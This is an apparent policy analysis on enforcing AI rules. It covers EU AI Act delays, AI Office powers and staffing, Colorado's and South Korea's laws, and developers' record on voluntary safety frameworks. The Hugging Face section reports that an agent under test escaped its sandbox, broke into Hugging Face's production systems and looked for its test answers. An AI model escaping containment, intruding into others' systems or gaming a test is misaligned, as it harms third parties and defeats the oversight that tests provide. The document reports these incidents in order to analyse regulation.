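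The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise. Besides enforcing the GPAI rules, the Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems built by the provider of their underlying model, such as a developer's chatbot that runs on its own model. It is also the only supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement and banking. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, make the company's commitments legally binding and impose daily penalties until it complies. Christoph warned that the extra work would strain an already understaffed office. Still, the Omnibus left frontier developers with an additional ban, a more powerful supervisor and no extra time to meet their GPAI duties.

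### How to price a delay

The benefit lost to a delay depends on how much of the harm that a rule could prevent occurs during the delay. Suppose a funder counts the benefits of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems over the ten years from August 2026. If the risk is the same every year, a 16-month delay loses about 13% of the benefit (16 of 120 months).

The loss is larger if the risk is concentrated at the start. Suppose that the first year carries 100 units of risk and each later year carries 30% less than the one before, so that the second year carries 70 and the third 49. The ten years carry 324 units in total, and the delay covers all of the first year and a third of the second:

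Even risk: 16 ÷ 120 = 13%
Risk falling by 30% each year: (100 + 70 ÷ 3) ÷ 324 = 38%

"Declines at 30% a year" can also mean that the risk falls continuously at that rate. If the funder also counts benefits with no end date, the loss is 1 − e^(−0.3 × 16/12), or 1 − e^(−0.4), which is about 33%. This figure is lower mainly because a continuous rate of 30% reduces the risk by only about 26% over a full year. Either reading is usable as long as the funder says which one it uses.

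For hiring software and similar systems, the risk may well grow as more employers use them. If it grew by 30% each year, the same delay would lose only about 3% of the benefit, so the assumption about timing can change the answer more than tenfold. A steep early decline would fit the view that the next two or three years of frontier AI are the most dangerous, but the GPAI duties address that danger, and the EU did not postpone them.

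The simple sum can also understate the loss because older systems are exempt. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus moved this cut-off to the new dates too. The legislators clarified that a company that sells a single unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same model. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore escape the rules for years. If tools launched during the delay carried 10% of the later risk, the total loss under even risk would be 22% instead of 13%. However, frequent software updates may end many exemptions early, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

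A second postponement would add to the loss. For a funder who saw a 30% chance of another 12-month delay, the expected total delay would be 19.6 months, which means a loss of 16% if risk is spread evenly over time.

On the other side, the supporters' argument suggests that the delay may cost less than this, or even pay for itself. Suppose that without standards only 30% of companies would have complied in substance during the first 16 months, and 50% after that. Suppose also that waiting for the standards raises the later figure to 60%. With these invented figures, the share of the rule's full value that it achieves over ten years is:

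Start on time: (13.3% × 0.3) + (86.7% × 0.5) = 47%
Start 16 months late: 86.7% × 0.6 = 52%

The delay breaks even if later compliance rises from 50% to about 55%. That modest improvement depends on the standards being ready by December 2027, and nobody can check yet whether it will happen.

A single discount for the whole AI Act would be inaccurate for a funder interested in several parts of it, because the EU postponed only some of the rules. Suppose that 70 of the 100 points of benefit the funder hopes for come from the GPAI duties and 30 from the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Taking 13% off everything leaves 87 points, but taking it off only the postponed high-risk rules leaves about 96.

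### Colorado: a law that never applied

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the first broad AI laws in the United States in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators later moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Polis signed a law replacing it on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

Colorado's old law would have made companies take reasonable care to prevent their AI from discriminating, assess its impact every year and report discrimination to the state's Attorney General. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new law drops all of this. Instead, a company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the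 company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. On request, it must also let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. These duties may help individuals, but a company can meet them without testing whether its software discriminates.

The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. Enforcement may start later. xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and the court has barred the Attorney General from starting enforcement for a set period, as both sides jointly requested. The Attorney General's department published revised draft rules in October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw,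 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that this promise does not bind the department and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, a risk that an estimate based only on how many companies would obey the law would have missed. The law may still achieve a little of what Colorado wanted if some companies keep the testing programmes they built because of it. Jones Walker notes that some companies built these programmes to earn a legal defence that the old law offered, and advises them to keep the programmes although the new law no longer rewards them.

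### South Korea: a law in force without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The government had already announced a grace period of at least a year, in which it would advise companies instead of investigating or fining them. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend the grace period, and the US International Trade Administration notes that it allows for exceptional cases. IAPP's more critical *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

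The postponed fines are at most 30 million won, about $20,300, and a company has to pay only if it ignores an order to correct a violation. Such a fine would hardly affect a large developer even if it were certain, so the country loses little deterrence by waiting. The pause in investigations probably does more harm, because the government learns less about which companies comply.

For frontier AI, the grace period made even less difference at first. The Act's safety duties apply only to models above a technical threshold, based partly on the computing power used in training. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met that threshold. A funder interested in frontier safety would have had to estimate the law's initial effect on those models as close to zero because of its coverage, whether or not regulators imposed fines.

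The rest of the law has led to many questions and few formal decisions. By September 2026 the government's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the duty to label AI-generated content and related transparency rules, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, an article in a Korean technology newspaper. Companies must also judge for themselves whether their product counts as "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, and can ask the ministry to confirm. Only about ten had done so, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026), a report in a Seoul daily. Few products may come close to being high-impact, or companies may see no reason to ask while nobody is checking.

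Amazon Web Services' regional head of AI policy praised South Korea for giving guidance first, calling this the right order, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The company sells AI services in the country and so benefits from the delay, but European legislators made the same argument about missing standards. The South Korean ministry is now rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, when the first year of the grace period ends. It has also said the work could take until mid-2027, which would give it a reason to extend the grace period.

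## Do EU regulators have the staff and powers to enforce the AI Act?

The European Commission gained the power to punish AI companies in August 2026 and, unlike South Korea's government, announced no pause in using it. By early December its AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any of them or imposed a fine. A funder has to judge from these four months, and from the Office's powers and staff, how likely the Office is to notice that a developer isn't complying and to make the developer change.

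### What the AI Office can order a developer to do

The Office usually starts with technical talks with developers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". The Commission says the Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. The AI Act sets out those powers in four articles of increasing severity, much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company has to provide, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores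 that one too.

Under Article 92, the Office can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so if a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, formally warns of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the servers it runs on. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own staff have, and can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

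Finding testers may be harder than getting access. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a GPAI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and many of the qualified ones have probably worked for the companies that build them.

Once the Office has found a problem, Article 93 lets it require the developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing act lets the Commission order temporary measures on preliminary evidence, even before it opens formal proceedings. These measures explicitly include keeping a model off the market.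 For a funder worried about dangerous models, this power could matter more than the fines, because the Commission could act before a developer releases the model. However, a developer would probably challenge such an order in court, and nobody knows how a court would rule.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, 3% would be €600,000, so the €15 million ceiling applies. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to impose the penalty, so a company does not escape a fine just because the investigation is slow.

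The maximum fine for a GPAI provider that ignores an information request or refuses access to a model is 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for other breaches. The note on Mondaq and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report, both give this figure. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, but that comes from Article 99, which covers false information that companies give to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. The difference matters because a developer with something serious to hide might prefer a small fine to an inspection. For the invented developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum for refusing access is $1.5 billion at 3%, compared with $500 million at 1%.

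### How many people do the work

Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models. Not all of the 140 work on enforcement. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has six units. Besides the safety unit, one deals with regulation and compliance, and the other four work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation.

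Press reports from around 2 August gave slightly lower numbers for the safety unit. Stan (2026) reported 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, tportal reported 37, and the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported about 35 in *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story from 31 July, describes a new team and says the EU is expanding the Office by 38 people. A funder should not simply add these 38 to the 40 already in the safety unit, because the two numbers are very close and Dagens PS puts the whole Office at about 145 in August, only a few more than in June. The reporter may have counted the existing unit as a new team, or most of the 38 may not have started work yet.

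Some of the new posts are also for other tasks. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people, who may never work on frontier models, to handle the wider supervision that the AI Omnibus would bring and to run a "sandbox", where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's guidance.

The AI Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, reported that the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. EU staff pay little tax, but this makes up little of the difference. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applicants must also be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities.

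The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce its choice, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, until more than a year and a half later, around the time enforcement began. Abate works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, which is close to what the job requires.

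Transformer compares the AI Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In August 2025 the Institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and can hire people of nearly any nationality. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025. The Institute has no AI law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on research and testing. The AI Office has fewer staff, even though it also has to write guidance, assess companies' documents and prepare cases that will stand up in court.

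### Why headcount is a weak measure

Several critics want a much larger team. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervise GPAI models by 2030, about four times the size of the current safety unit. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units.

Those numbers would be tiny for a regulator that oversees thousands of companies, as the FDA does with trial sponsors, but the AI Office oversees far fewer. If ten developers build the most advanced models, the safety unit already has four officials for each of them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that regulators should concentrate on this small group and not wait for a major incident.

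Whether four officials per developer are enough depends on how long the work takes. Suppose that a proper evaluation occupies six people for two months, which is one person-year, and that a 36-person unit can spend a third of its time on evaluations. Suppose also that the ten developers each release three major models a year:

36 staff: 36 ÷ 3 = 12 evaluations a year, for 30 models
160 staff: 160 ÷ 3 = 53 evaluations a year, for 30 models

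With these invented figures, the present unit could test every developer's best model and have capacity for two more evaluations. The larger team could test every model and still have people for investigations. But if each evaluation took three times as much work, the present unit would manage only 4 a year and the larger one about 18. The case for 160 staff therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to evaluate a model well, which will probably get harder as agents take on longer tasks.

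The Office can also get outside help. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 members, and people who work with AI companies can report breaches through a secure whistleblower tool. One engineer who reports that a company skipped its safety tests could save the Office months of work. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. But the panel's members are only advisers, and even with this help the Office still needs officials who can decide what to investigate and argue with a developer's lawyers.

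Enforcement depends on how the Office divides its time as well as on its size. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. If it does, funders should expect stricter enforcement on those two risks than they would from headcount alone, and weaker enforcement on discrimination.

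### National authorities

National regulators enforce the rules on most other AI systems, including the software employers use to screen applicants. Member states were supposed to designate these regulators by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement a year later, it did not say how many countries had designated or funded one. It said only that enforcement would depend on governments making sure the regulators were "properly designated and adequately resourced", which suggests that some were not.

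Ireland, for example, started late. Its government published the outline of a bill in February 2026 and planned to have a national AI Office by August, according to a company blog, FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* (2026). Other countries may choose a different structure. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), Novelli, Hacker and colleagues compared three. A new agency can recruit AI specialists but takes a long time to set up. An existing regulator can start sooner and knows its own industry, but may neglect others. They thought the best balance was a centre of AI experts inside an existing regulator, such as Germany's banking or network regulator, although it too could struggle to recruit technical staff.

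Gaps between countries matter for hiring software but not for the GPAI duties, which the AI Office alone enforces. Suppose half of the EU's job applicants live in countries with a working authority, where 60% of companies comply in substance, and only 30% comply elsewhere. The average is 45%, so a funder who looked only at the better-prepared countries would overestimate compliance by a third. The late countries have some time to catch up before the high-risk rules start, but the bans and the transparency duties already apply.

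### The first information requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, dates the AI Office's first requests to 24 August 2026, but the note on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The error may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

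One set of requests was about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions go well beyond checking that a document exists. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Office was already in close contact with them.

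The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that, according to Virkkunen, had not published their training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. A year after the duty to publish began, a sizeable group of companies had apparently failed at one of the Act's simplest tasks. Some of them may not have had to publish yet, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The count also can't be converted into a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many companies provide GPAI models in the EU.

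Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and says that it now expects providers to have their documents ready. As a lawyer who sells compliance services, Mätzler has some interest in saying this, but the requests fit the description. The next few months should show whether the Office is willing to go further. It will have achieved a lot without any fines if most of the 30 companies publish a summary after one letter. But if they ignore the letter and nothing happens, other small providers will notice that there were no consequences.

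### The Hugging Face break-in

The Office's most important case began before it had any power to fine. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. An agent running on two OpenAI models was supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but it found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and looked there for the answers to its test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions and found that other models and datasets on its platform were unaffected.

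Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The models had internet access because of a configuration error at Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, not because they had found a way out themselves. They got into the systems through weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

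Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before the public heard of them, as an official confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is modest evidence that the Act improves reporting, but the companies also chose to tell the public and might have told the Commission even without a legal duty.

The Commission later decided it needed more information than the companies had volunteered. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the investigation on 14 October. KultureGeek says each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

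On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The replies came four and a half months after the break-in, long enough for a frontier developer to release another model. The Commission can move faster under the urgent procedure, but apparently did not think these cases called for it.

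### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legal specialists think this exemption covers the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. The Commission reads the Act more broadly, as covering models that escape from testing and affect the EU market, but that reading has less clear support in the text.

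The Commission has some good arguments that the exemption for testing before release does not apply. According to Hardwareluxx, the exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to run such a test, but its agent attacked real servers. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of both developing and selling them. That duty would have little point if everything a developer did before release were exempt. The exemption may also not cover one of the two models, which Stan identifies as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU on 9 July, it can't easily claim that this was testing before release.

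Timing may also be disputed, because the duties for new GPAI models applied in July but the power to fine did not start until August. A court may have to decide whether the Commission can punish a failure that happened in between. That question would not arise for later failures, such as not improving a risk assessment after the break-in.

A funder can put the uncertainty into an estimate of coverage. Suppose that 60 of every 100 points of risk arise after a model's release and 40 while the developer is testing it or using it internally. If the courts reject the Commission's view, the Act reaches 60 points. If they accept it, the Act still reaches only part of the other 40, because the Commission's reading covers only models that escape. If that part is half, the total is 80 points:

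Even odds in court: (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 80) = 70 points

The court's decision would move the estimate by only 10 points either way. The share of risk that arises before release matters more. If it were 70 points instead of 40, the same calculation would give 47.5, and a funder who assumed full coverage would value the Act at more than double that estimate.

### How long a fine might take

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best guide to how the Commission will enforce the GPAI rules, because the Commission also enforces the DSA directly against large technology companies. The DSA's duties for the biggest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. It issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after opening that case.

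If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2027 and takes equally long, the first fine under the GPAI rules would come in early 2029. By then both companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times. A funder who thinks the next two or three years are the most dangerous should give little weight to the fine and concentrate on what developers do while the proceedings are under way.

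Christoph argues that the early DSA investigations changed behaviour without fines. He says platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission was asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He offers no measurements, and Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills found that sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Paper mills are an imperfect comparison, however, because Commission investigations get worldwide press coverage and AI companies sell to businesses that care about security.

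The AI Office may be slower than the DSA team, which Christoph says had more staff and could draw on years of experience with EU competition law. The AI Office also has to decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment for a technology that changes every few months. But the break-ins are unusually well documented, and the companies disclosed them themselves. In the DSA cases, the Commission had to gather from the outside much of its evidence on how platforms work.

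American pressure could slow enforcement further. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to punish an American company despite that risk, but it might be more cautious about an untested law and a disputed reading of it. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers early. Touzet, whose organisation was one of them, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Proceedings opened by the end of January would fall just inside that period.

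The cases could also end without a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic might offer to isolate their test environments better and let outsiders check them, and the Commission could make those commitments binding. That could reduce the risk of another escape more than a fine in 2029 would, if the Office has enough skilled staff to check that the companies comply.

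## Do developers keep voluntary commitments and codes of practice?

If the Commission ends its dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic by accepting commitments, it will rely on companies that have made many promises before. Developers signed commitments with the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and no regulator could fine them for breaking either set. From their record since then, a funder can judge roughly how companies behave when they risk only their reputation. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it still has legal duties under the AI Act.

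### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included red-teaming their models (attacking them to find dangerous behaviour), protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

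Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the early signers already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. If they are right, the early signers' higher average reflects their existing practices more than any effect of signing.

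Scores also varied greatly between commitments. The average for watermarking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models, and most of these companies got full marks anyway. Leaving watermarking out lowers the overall average from 53% to 47%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the product, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. The average score for red-teaming was 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks on the White House's list.

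Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the scoring table but is listed in the text as scoring zero. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its disclosures. A developer with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers accepted companies' own statements as evidence and gave credit for any constructive step. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents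 the detection of child abuse.

The White House also set up no way to check on the companies, and much of the commitments' wording was too vague to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers report after six months on what they did for each commitment, especially what they would not have done without it. Funders most need to know that last part, and the scores don't measure it.

### The Seoul commitments

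The Seoul commitments included a promise that is easier to verify. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signers to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below them.

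By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, including France's Mistral, had published nothing that METR counted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signers had published a framework.

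The deadline may have prompted some companies to publish their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected every public version of the twelve frameworks, gives the publication dates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can't explain why those three exist. But Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published between 3 February 2025 and 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. Sponsors of clinical trials rushed in a similar way before their legal deadline. Nvidia published a week after the summit opened. xAI's document was only a draft, and the company didn't replace it with a final version until August.

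Some companies published a framework without keeping the rest of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development. The Seoul text required every signer to address halting development, but only 40% of the signers published a framework that did so, out of the 60% that published one at all.

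A framework can also mention a topic without committing the company to much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem for a funder is that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

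### How developers rewrite their frameworks

Developers can also change a framework after publishing it. The Seoul text allows this if companies explain the changes publicly. Zhu set out to measure how the commitments changed and whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own explanation.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu examined individual commitments, such as a promise to test a model at a certain point in its training, and classified each as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document, or new in the later version. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, when it applied, or whether the company "will" or merely "may" do something. The comparison produced 710 commitment instances.

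Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed a commitment or moved it elsewhere. That figure can easily mislead, because it leaves out commitments that stayed the same and 173 new ones. Dividing by all of the roughly 536 commitments in the older versions gives a different picture:

Weakened, removed or moved: 230 ÷ 536 = 43%
Strengthened: about 14%
Unchanged: about 43%

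A commitment therefore had a 57% chance of going through one of these revisions without being weakened. Weakenings included small changes and changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways but weakened it in others. New commitments offset some of the losses, though a third of the new commitments came from a single revision by Meta. Zhu also left out most of Anthropic's smaller revisions, so the 57% describes fairly large rewrites better than routine updates.

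Developers weakened some important promises. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as AI speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. Its newer definition dropped the number and compared the pace only with "historical rates". In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but its 2025 framework left this to the company's discretion. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The new text covered only models that exceed the current frontier, while the old text also covered those that match it.

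Regulation may have weakened one voluntary commitment. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning its schedule with "regulatory obligations". The GPAI Code also requires a review at least every twelve months. If Microsoft was following the Code, a rule meant as a minimum led it to do less than it had promised voluntarily. A funder who assumes that a law can only add to existing practice would miss such a loss.

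#### How many changes did developers announce?

The developer had published some account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, for eight of the twelve pairs. xAI had published none for the other four. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of each of the 392 material changes, including additions, in the eight pairs.

The accounts clearly identified 36% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 30%. Zhu calls a change "silent" if the reader could not identify it. The share of silent changes is 64% under the strict measure, which includes the vague mentions, and 30% under the lenient measure, which does not. The strict measure is useful for cases like the number Google DeepMind dropped. The company announced that it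 had "sharpened" its definitions, and a reader would be unlikely to infer from this that a number was gone.

Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal (33% and 30%). Companies therefore seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and the people who write these summaries may simply be more interested in what is new.

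#### Can a language model count broken promises?

Zhu relied heavily on AI for the counting, with a Claude model making the first pass through all 710 instances. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted most of the rest after a spot check. The later reliability checks also used Claude models, and no human other than Zhu coded any of the data independently. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. There is no obvious sign that this helped Anthropic, since leaving the company out lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

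Some of these results are more reliable than others. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 instances, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was over 0.9 on whether a change was material and on its direction, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate was 53% in an earlier round of coding and fell to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. A funder can therefore put reasonable weight on the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, but much less on the 30% figure.

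Companies could easily fix the announcement problem by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which removed its best-known promise. When Zhu traced one of the five marked-up revisions, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's two accompanying written summaries left two of the changes unclear.

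### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause the development and release of more capable models if it could not put adequate safety measures in place before those models reached the next level of danger. Few developers have made a promise that could cost them more. If the invented developer from earlier had to pause a new model worth $5 billion a year for six months, it would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue.

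Anthropic began to weaken the promise in October 2024. Zhu found that a revision that month replaced the general commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and that Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the change. A narrower promise to pause training remained until version 3.0 removed it, effective 24 February 2026.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it made this change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, adds that Anthropic had always warned in earlier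 versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The reasoning is coherent, because if one company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later from developers who take less care. In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The policy also now requires regular reports on the risks of the company's models and outside review of some of those reports, which could make Anthropic's decisions easier to check.

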